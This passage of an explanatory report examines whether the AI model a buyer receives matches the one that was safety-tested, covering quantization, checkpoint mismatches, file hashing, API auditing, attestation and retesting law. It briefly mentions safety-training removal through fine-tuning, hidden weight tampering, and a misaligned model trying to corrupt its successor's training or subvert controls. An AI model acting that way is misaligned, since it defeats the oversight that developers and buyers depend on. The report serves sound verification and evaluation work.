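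That judgement may have been right, since the base model was the same and OpenAI describes the extra training as incremental. But a small amount of training can change a model a lot. Guo and colleagues found that training on 100 harmless examples removed most of a Llama model's refusals. The content-safety tests would probably have caught a collapse like that, but they would have been less likely to catch a new weakness to the persistent human attackers that a red team imitates.

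Outside assessors saw more of o3, the next major model in the series. OpenAI says in its survey answers, published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that the assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. They could therefore compare the versions if they had time to run the same tests twice.

The best-known mismatches concern capability. In December 2024, the ARC Prize foundation tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The preview solved 75.7 percent within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. In the foundation's tests of the version OpenAI released the following April, o3 solved 41 percent at the low reasoning setting and 53 percent at the medium one. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The two also had different amounts of computing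 power, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap.

Also in April 2025, Meta entered its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The version it entered was experimental and tuned for conversation, and it reached second place. The version that people could download later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

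In both cases, the public associated one version's score with another version of the same name. Neither case involved safety tests, and a model can rank lower with voters without being less safe.

A developer can also change a model because of its test results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes an example from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). After finding that two new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The adjustment produced new versions, so any earlier results are for models that customers never received. The developer also needs to measure over-refusal again.

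OpenAI sometimes publishes new results for an ordinary update. It added information about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September 2026. Fifteen days later, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card for updated versions of both models, with sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations and alignment. Retesting after an update therefore seems practical, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources.

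### Quantized models with published results

A developer can avoid a mismatch in precision by testing the quantized build it releases. For example, OpenAI finished training its gpt-oss models with most of their weights already in MXFP4, a format that takes 4.25 bits per weight, and says it ran all its evaluations in that format. Taken literally, that includes the safety tests.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It used quantization-aware training to prepare most of the weights for a 4-bit format, then reported all its benchmark results at 4 bits. Those benchmarks covered abilities such as reasoning, coding and web search, so they show that Moonshot tested the 4-bit version's capabilities, but not whether it tested that version's refusals.

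A match of this kind applies only to the developer's own file, not to a build that a vendor has fine-tuned and quantized again.

Google released 4-bit builds of its Gemma 3 models in April 2025, also using quantization-aware training. It reported that this training cut the rise in perplexity from quantization by 54 percent. That suggests the training helped preserve text quality, but Xu and colleagues found that a small rise in perplexity doesn't rule out a loss of refusals.

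Meta has published safety scores for quantized builds of Llama Guard, a model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. For the version with eight billion weights, it compared the original with an 8-bit build:

| Test of replies | Original | 8-bit build |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught, English | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| Harmless replies flagged, English | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmful replies caught, other languages | 80.5% | 78.5% |
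| Harmless replies flagged, other languages | 3.3% | 3.1% |

The English results barely changed. In other languages, the 8-bit build missed 21.5 percent of harmful replies instead of 19.5 percent. The increase could be partly due to chance, but a hospital with many patients who don't speak English would want to test the 8-bit build.

Meta also made a 4-bit Llama Guard for phones. It takes up about 440 megabytes, a seventh of the size of the one-billion-weight model it came from. In English, its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.904, compared with 0.899 for the larger model. It wrongly flagged 8.4 percent of harmless content, while the larger model wrongly flagged 9.0 percent.

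These figures show that a developer can publish safety results for the exact build that people download. They don't establish that rounding to 4 bits is harmless, because Meta also removed parts of the network and trained the small model to imitate the eight-billion-weight Llama Guard, and that training could have made up for damage from the rounding. Llama Guard only classifies text, so its scores don't measure whether a quantized chatbot would still refuse a harmful request.

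### Why developers test before the final checkpoint

Developers test earlier checkpoints partly to save time. A red team may need weeks, and training usually continues in the meantime. Pausing training until the red team finished would delay the release. Even then, the developer would train the model further to fix the failures the team reported, so the team would still have tested an older version.

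The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that a former member of OpenAI's technical staff considered it bad practice to release a model different from the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

OpenAI could test that claim by running the 2,141-prompt comparison described earlier on both versions, which would be a small job for a company of its size. Time pressure is a good reason to start human red teaming early, but not to skip repeating the automated tests on the final version.

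Some tests are also too demanding for most outsiders to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Outside assessors reviewed the method instead of running the experiments themselves. OpenAI said this was because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. After the assessors commented, OpenAI changed the final fine-tuning process and recorded which of their suggestions it had adopted.

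That experiment is unusual because it tested what could happen to the weights after release. But it was designed around a malicious expert, so it might not show what happens when a well-meaning vendor quantizes the model or trains it on hospital records.

Testing can also continue after release. In its card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many requests, and that it will keep searching while the model is in use. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a defence and tests again. These changes should make the product safer over time, but they also make the launch results gradually go out of date.

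Some critics have the opposite complaint, that outsiders see a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint can't catch harm that occurs while a company is developing the model and using it internally. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

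Despite this argument, the final version still needs to be tested. Apollo is concerned with what a model might do inside the company before release, and final tests come too late for that. But a hospital needs to know how the model it receives will answer nurses, which can't be learned from early tests.

### What outside evaluators can see

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence privately and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

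METR's six-person team has company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list important evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust its judgement about what that evidence shows.

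METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The verdict doesn't cover Mythos 5.1, which came out seven weeks after that date and for which Anthropic's card describes separate tests by METR.

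OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have described their assignments:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for attempts by models to subvert their own training or the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access.
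- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour after the later stages of training, as it sets out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

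What an assessment covers matters to a buyer as much as how much access the assessor has. An assessor with access to a developer's internal systems could compare the weights on its servers with the weights it tested, and rerun a safety test at the precision customers receive. Apollo's four areas of study do not include that comparison, and Transluce's assignment is to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests. Buyers who want to know whether the served model matches the tested one still have to ask the developer or look for evidence themselves.

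## How can a buyer check that the model served is the model tested?

A buyer who has the model's files can check whether they exactly match the files the testers used. The hospitals in the earlier example have the files, because the assistant runs in their own server rooms and on their tablets. If a buyer can only send prompts to someone else's server, they have to judge from the answers, which give statistical evidence at best.

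### When the buyer has the files

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code has 64 characters however large the file is. Anyone who runs the calculation on the same file gets the same code, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one.

A quantized build therefore never has the same hash as its original. If the test report includes the hash of the tested file, a hospital can hash the file on its own server and see whether the two hashes match. In the example they would not match, because the red team tested build A and the hospital has build B.

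Two files with identical weights can have different hashes, because a file also holds details such as the model's name and licence. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ignored these details and compared only the weights, one block (or "tensor") at a time. One quantized build of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 was available in four places, three of them under unrelated names. File hashes revealed two of the three copies, but only the tensor comparison revealed the third.

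A hash also doesn't show who made a file. To show that, the publisher can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that developers sign the full-precision weights, while people who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized file that somebody else made. That person could sign the quantized file too, but they could also sign a file they had tampered with.

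Model hubs such as Hugging Face let uploaders name the base model a file came from. This helps a buyer find the original, but it is only the uploader's claim. If the uploader quantized a fine-tuned model, the base model named may be its parent rather than the fine-tuned model itself.

### Rebuilding a quantized file

To check that a quantized file came from a particular original, someone can repeat the quantization and compare the results. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether outsiders could do this. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data seemed to be available. But none fully recorded how the publisher had compiled the quantization program and on what type of processor, and both can affect the result.

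Two computers can produce different quantized files from the same model because they round intermediate results differently. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, one program may round only the final answer, while another also rounds after the multiplication. This tiny difference can change the scale that the software picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored 4-bit values. With default settings, an Apple computer and a Linux computer produced different files in three of four formats. Changing one compiler setting made the two computers' files match in all four formats, with almost no effect on text quality.

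Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight published files. They matched one using only what the publisher's pages disclosed, and seven after adding the compiler setting and the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. They also needed the publisher's own calibration file. When they recalculated that file from the same text, the numbers differed slightly, which changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

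If the rebuilt file doesn't match exactly, the buyer can only check whether the differences look like ordinary rounding, which leaves room for tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could hide about two million small edits among the differences that arise between computers without any tampering. Targeted edits can be even harder to spot. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the weights for a single token, and the model then answered that the opposite of hot is "hot". A similar edit failed on another of their three prompts.

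An exact match doesn't rule out every attack. If someone has altered the original weights so that the model misbehaves only after quantization, quantizing those weights again, even correctly, will reproduce the attack.

### A minimal record

The vendor can make these checks possible by delivering a short signed record with each build. For build B it might contain:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Original | Hash of build A's 16-bit weights |
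| Adapter | Hash of the shared adapter, its round number (40) and the hash of the 4-bit build it was trained on |
| Quantization tool | Name, release, compiler settings and type of processor |
| Quantization settings | Format of each part of the model |
| Calibration data | Hash of the exact calibration file, or "none" |
| Build | Hash of every delivered file |
| Test report | Date, and hash of the build that the testers used |

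The hospital should first compare the last two entries. If the test report contains build A's hash, it covers a different build, no matter how similar the product names are.

The hospital can also check the adapter entry by hashing its own copy from round forty and comparing the result with the entry. It can't retrain the adapter without the other hospitals' records.

The build entry has to cover more than the weights. For example, it has to include the chat template, which is the format that the software puts around each message before the model reads it. Patodiya tested two versions of a coding model whose files had no template, and they solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With the correct template and the same weights, they solved 98 and 101.

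The settings entry may need more than the format's name. *Beyond Bitwidth* (2026) notes that "NVFP4", the name of a 4-bit format, doesn't show whether the software also rounds activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers.

#### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components in a format that programs can read. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to list each quantized file as a separate component. One example is a repository that holds four GGUF versions of the same Qwen model, from 4 to 8 bits. If a bill named only the repository, the buyer could not tell which of the four versions it described.

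Government guidance is less specific. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials. They include the model's version, hash, hashing method and lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. The list doesn't include precision or quantization settings, so a vendor could follow it in full without disclosing either. The guidance is voluntary. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects it to change as AI develops, according to its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

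Guidance for software in general followed in July, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), it also applies to AI software and online services.

### A matching file can still be broken

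Even a perfect match proves only that the buyer has the intended file, and Patodiya shows that this can offer little assurance. The study tested 305 builds from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. It used 15 short programming tasks for every build, then the full set of 164 for builds that did far worse than higher-precision versions of the same model.

Seven builds solved six tasks or fewer, and six of the seven builds solved none. All seven were low-bit builds of models with at most four billion weights. They produced text at normal speed without crashing or showing an error, but one wrote strings of unrelated words and another stopped after writing the opening of a function.

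Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights, and every tensor matched. The files were exactly what the quantization software was supposed to produce, so they would have passed a hash or signature check. Four of the five came from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and had been quantized without calibration data. With calibration data, the scores of three of the four rose from 0 to between 76 and 113 tasks, while the fourth stayed poor. The 1.5-billion-weight version of the model still worked after the same uncalibrated quantization, so a buyer couldn't have identified the broken files from the method alone.

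The library was still serving the same five files in October 2026, two months after the first tests. The 15-task check takes about 30 seconds per build, and none of 66 builds that passed it was found to be broken in further testing. It measures programming, so a build that passes could still no longer refuse harmful requests. But a buyer can use it to reject a broken build before spending time on a safety test.

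### When the buyer has only an interface

If the vendor moves the assistant to its own servers and the hospitals reach it over the internet, they no longer have a file to hash. Under the G7 guidance, the writer of a bill of materials should mark the hash as unknown if they cannot access the file.

The model's name is a partial check. A name like "assistant-2026-09-01" refers to one dated release, while an alias like "assistant-latest" switches to each new release. A hospital that tests an alias may be using a different model a week later without having changed anything.

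A dated name is better, but the buyer still has to trust the provider not to change the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) says that providers typically offer such names to signal that the model will stay the same. It also says that a provider might change what it serves for reasons such as running the model more efficiently or blocking new jailbreaks. The buyer may not be able to tell the precision from the date either, since a provider could serve the same release at 16 bits or 8.

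Asking a model for details such as its size and precision rarely works. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 5 percent of such attempts succeeded. The researchers also trained programs to tell text written by 8-bit versions from text written by the original models, using 10,000 samples per version. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

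Statistical tests do better, but they need something to compare the answers with:

| What the buyer uses | Available reference | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Model with public weights | The buyer's own copy | Whether the server behaves like those weights at the stated precision |
| Closed model through a reseller | The developer's own interface | Whether the reseller serves what the developer serves |
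| Closed model from its developer | The model's earlier answers | Whether something has changed since |

### Models with public weights

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed Model Equality Testing, which compares a set of replies from the server with a set from the buyer's own copy. One version scores the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where their tokens match. Suppose that, on average, two replies from the buyer's copy match at 12 positions, two replies from the server also match at 12, and a reply from the copy and one from the server match at 9. The difference between the sets is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the difference would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a difference of 6, the tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates the difference.

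This method is poor at detecting mild quantization. When Cai and colleagues tried it on 8-bit builds of smaller models, it detected them less than 20 percent of the time and usually about 5 percent, the same as its false alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but a provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the quantized build.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses more information from the buyer's copy. For each prompt, the tester generates about 100 replies with the copy and uses it to score how likely it would have been to produce the server's reply. The tester then ranks the server's reply among the 100. If the models are the same, the server's reply should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the server's replies keep landing near one end, the model is probably different. The paper's experiments covered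 quantized and fine-tuned models as well as complete replacements.

#### Using the same random numbers

Much of the difficulty comes from chatbots choosing their words partly at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this randomness by fixing the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers. A buyer and a provider who use the same seed, weights and settings should get almost the same text. In the paper's tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched.

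In the earlier example of a near tie, "I" scored 12.0 and "Sure" scored 11.6. Suppose the seed adds 0.1 to the first score and 0.9 to the second. The totals are 12.1 and 12.5, so the correct build should write "Sure". If the server writes "I" instead, the buyer records a gap of 0.4. Ordinary differences between computers cause a few small gaps, while a quantized build causes more and larger ones. The buyer averages the gaps over many tokens.

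With this method, 300 tokens of output, or a few paragraphs, were enough to distinguish 4-bit builds from 16-bit originals almost perfectly. Rounding the KV cache to 8 bits was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Detecting cache rounding is valuable for safety because Xu and colleagues found that it can remove refusals, and it leaves the weight files and their hashes unchanged.

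The buyer needs a computer that can run the original model, though checking a finished reply takes less computation than generating one. If the provider doesn't accept a random seed, the buyer can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice. The buyer can also measure the probability their copy assigns to the server's text, but this method needs five to ten times as many samples to detect some changes, including quantization.

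Simpler tests sometimes detect quantization too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that asking a model questions can reveal a 4-bit build sold as a 16-bit one, but that success depends on the questions and the model. A buyer should therefore check that a test detects a known 4-bit build before relying on it.

#### Checks by developers and marketplaces

Some developers check the companies that serve their models. Karvonen and colleagues report that Moonshot AI compared providers of Kimi K2 with a reference version and found some only 61 to 72 percent similar, by one rough measure of how the model used software tools. Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier now checks outside providers of its models. These results can help a buyer avoid a badly run service, but a comparison of tool use doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

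If a marketplace labels a provider's service "4-bit" or "8-bit", the buyer can use the label to decide what to test for, but not to identify the build. Two 4-bit builds can have quite different errors, and Ferrara found that such labels can misstate the number of bits per weight.

### Closed models

When a developer keeps its weights private, an outsider can't run a reference copy, but a buyer who uses a reseller can at least compare the reseller's replies with those from the developer's own service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with five simple questions in which the model picks an item, such as a letter, number or colour, from a list. Models differ in how often they pick each item. For example, one might choose 7 in 60 percent of its replies and another in 30 percent.

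The buyer asks the reseller each of five questions 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 replies per question from a trusted source. The 250 requests in an audit cost $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models priced. Collecting the reference answers cost up to $0.96, but the buyer can reuse them. For the same four models, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time.

That accuracy applies to swaps between the 16 models in the study, such as a cheap model sold as an expensive one. Miao and colleagues did not test quantized builds of the same model, which are probably harder to tell apart. The method also shows only whether the reseller's service matches the developer's. Both companies could be serving an 8-bit build of a model the developer tested at 16 bits.

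A buyer who goes directly to the developer can still find out whether the model has changed since a particular day. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes tests that compare a later reading with an initial one. It makes sense to take the first reading on the day of the buyer's own safety test, so that a change detected later means the service no longer behaves as it did when tested.

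These readings are most sensitive when the interface returns log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used them to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23 percent of the services it could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace, returned log probabilities.

### What an alarm means

An alarm doesn't prove that the provider changed the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same model, run on the same software with random sampling switched off, gave 80 different replies to 1,000 repeats of one prompt. Replies can differ because the order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how busy it is, and changing the order slightly changes the rounding.

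Different serving software can have a larger effect. One 30-billion-weight Qwen model, with identical weights, differed about as much between two serving programs as it did when researchers rounded its cache to 8 bits. Bugs can matter more than either. Anthropic disclosed one that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the company's service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

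An audit can also raise an alarm when the provider changes its settings or instructions but serves the same model. When Miao and colleagues made small changes to the settings or added a neutral instruction, up to 31 percent of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised an alarm. When the added instructions asked for a certain style or format of answer, the figure was 99 to 100 percent for one DeepSeek model. These alarms are partly valid for a hospital, because new instructions can also change what a model refuses.

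None of these tests shows whether a change is harmful. A model might pick different colours but refuse exactly as before, or pick the same colours but refuse less often. If a test detects a change, the hospital needs to repeat its safety test on the service as it now runs.

A check that finds no difference doesn't prove that the buyer is getting the tested model. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Buyers can make this harder by varying their questions and mixing them with ordinary traffic.

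### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation could replace this guesswork with evidence nearly as strong as a hash of the model file. Some chips can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs the result with a key that the provider can't copy. If that program also hashes the model's weights, the buyer can check the signature and compare the weights' hash with the one in the test report.

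Cai and colleagues considered attestation promising in 2025 and pointed to Nvidia hardware that supports it, but noted that the provider must have suitable equipment and choose to use it. A buyer can't add attestation from outside. Liu and Tsai treat it as a fallback for builds that nobody can reproduce exactly, which may include those quantized with GPTQ or AWQ on graphics cards.

Purely mathematical proofs need no special chip, but they are far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights, or more than nine days for a 300-token reply. Attestation is much faster, but it is little use to a hospital unless the safety report includes the hash of the build the testers used.

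## When do laws and standards require a changed model to be tested again?

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in the EU, California and New York don't require a new safety test merely because a vendor has quantized a model or trained it further. Most of the rules depend on how much the change affects the model's risks. A vendor may therefore have to test the changed model to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

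| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers a new assessment | 4-bit build | Fifty more federated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, or whoever substantially modifies the system | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Only if it affects compliance | Likely if behaviour shifts, unless planned at the first assessment |
| EU compute threshold | Companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model | Using over a third of the original training compute | No | No, in practice |
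| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced models that sign it | A change that undermines the case that risks are acceptable | Only if behaviour changes materially | Same, but further training is a named example |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Depends on the developer's criteria | Depends on the developer's criteria |
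| US medical device rules | Device manufacturers | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Not if an approved plan covers it and it passes | Not if an approved plan covers them and they pass |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Medical devices that need outside certification also count, so the hospital assistant could be high-risk if its answers about medication make it such a device. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy and robustness.

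The AI Act requires a new assessment after a later "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, explains that this means a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Quantizing the assistant doesn't change its purpose, so the need for a new assessment depends on whether quantizing affects compliance. The vendor probably needs one if the 4-bit build gives less accurate medication answers or is much easier to jailbreak, but probably not if tests show that it behaves like the original. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* sets a lower threshold, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, but a recital can't override the definition.

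These rules on modification apply to systems already on the market. If the vendor quantizes the assistant before its first sale, the 4-bit build is the product, and the first assessment has to cover it.

The Act has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, such as models trained further in federated rounds. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to these systems don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Fifty planned rounds with the same hospitals and the same kind of records could therefore go ahead without a new assessment. The vendor would still have to show that the model stayed within the planned limits, mainly by testing it, since the vendor can't read the records.

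Without such a plan, the rules are less clear. CERRE considers routine retraining on new data of the same kind to be a borderline case, because performance may shift between groups of people. It wants regulators to list the kinds of change that can matter. Its own examples include fine-tuning, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and unlearning, but not quantization. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026.

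When a modified product needs a new assessment, EU product guidance, as CERRE summarises it, lets the manufacturer keep earlier tests of anything the modification did not affect. That works well when a manufacturer replaces one part of a machine, but it is harder to apply to a language model because the vendor can't tell without testing which behaviour quantization has affected.

Whoever makes the substantial modification must arrange the new assessment. If a hospital substantially modified the assistant by quantizing it, the hospital would become its provider and take on this duty. The original vendor would have to cooperate, and under a 2026 amendment it could be fined for failing to do so.

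#### When these duties begin

The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission may also limit the Act's duties where product law already gives equal protection, and must specify those cases by August 2027.

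Systems on the market before 2 August 2028 are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If the vendor sells the assistant to its first hospital in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design to others, but a significant design change after 2 August would bring the assistant under the full rules. The regulation doesn't specify whether lowering the model's precision counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

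Technical standards could eventually clarify the required tests. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, with later updates) reports that by 21 October 2026, only one of the planned official standards for high-risk AI had been published, covering how providers manage quality. The rest were still in development.

### Can quantization reach the compute threshold?

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes the change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the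 original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, and that running a model takes two. Suppose the hospital vendor's base model has eight billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

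- original training = 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- threshold = a third of that = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

Running Kaya's calibration sample of 65,536 tokens through this model takes about 10¹⁵ operations, and the threshold is roughly 230 million times higher. Round-to-nearest takes even fewer operations because it needs no sample. Ordinary quantization therefore can't realistically reach the threshold. Quantization-aware training could reach it only if the vendor trained the model on another five trillion tokens.

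Fifty federated rounds also fall far short of the threshold. If twenty hospitals each train on 500 records of 1,000 tokens per round, they process 500 million tokens over the fifty rounds. That takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the vendor would need half a million rounds to reach it.

Compute is a poor guide to whether a model is still safe. Guo and colleagues' Llama model lost most of its refusals after training on 100 harmless examples, which would use a negligible share of the threshold. But a small company can tell beforehand whether a compute threshold applies to it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to exempt most companies that fine-tune models from a provider's duties.

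Even a company that crossed the threshold would have duties only for its modification, so it would not have to repeat all the original developer's work. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's law firm summary, *EU Commission* (2025), explains that anything the original developer later does to the model, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model's life. Its existing duties continue, but it never has a "new model" to register.

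None of this affects the high-risk rules. A vendor far below the threshold can still need a new conformity assessment for a medical product.

### The code of practice for the most advanced models

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks. They can choose to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how they do so. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only a few companies. Following the code helps a company demonstrate compliance but doesn't create a legal presumption that it complies.

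Before releasing a model, a signatory of the code sends the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined that explanation. One example in the code is further training after the main run that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed model. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

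Fifty rounds of federated learning are further training, so they fit the example if they materially change the model. The code doesn't mention quantization, but its list of examples is not exhaustive. A 4-bit build would probably require an update if it complied with many requests the original refused, but not if it behaved like the original.

The report must also describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ. A developer could list each precision it serves here, though the code doesn't explicitly require that. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. It would be sensible to include serving the model at a lower precision than the one tested.

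#### Relying on an earlier model

A signatory can do less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. For example, it may not need to give outside evaluators access after release, publish a summary of its model report or send six-monthly updates. It has to justify the comparison in the model report, separately for each systemic risk.

Under the code's second appendix, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the earlier model's. The developer must also not know of any difference, such as in architecture or safeguards, that could increase the risk.

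A 4-bit build would often meet the benchmark condition if the benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities, because rounding rarely makes a model more capable. But it may be less likely to refuse, so a developer that wants to use the exemption properly should also measure refusals and treat a material drop in them as a difference in safeguards.

Outside evaluators might not see the less capable build either. When the code requires a developer to give them access after release, the developer must offer its most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. If a company sells a model at 16 and 4 bits, the 16-bit build is probably the more capable one.

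### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, about 140 times as many as in the hospital example. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

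SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. One company could count every change of precision, while another counts only major retraining. A buyer can read these criteria, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee that anyone has assessed a particular 4-bit build. The law also doesn't cover a vendor that only quantizes or fine-tunes a frontier model, unless the vendor's own use of computing power meets the law's threshold.

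New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law. It also concerns frontier developers, so it is unlikely to require the hospital vendor to test again.

The most direct official advice comes from NIST's voluntary 2024 profile for generative AI, which recommends that organisations reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning it. The recommendation covers federated training rounds of any size but doesn't mention quantization.

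### Agreeing on changes in advance

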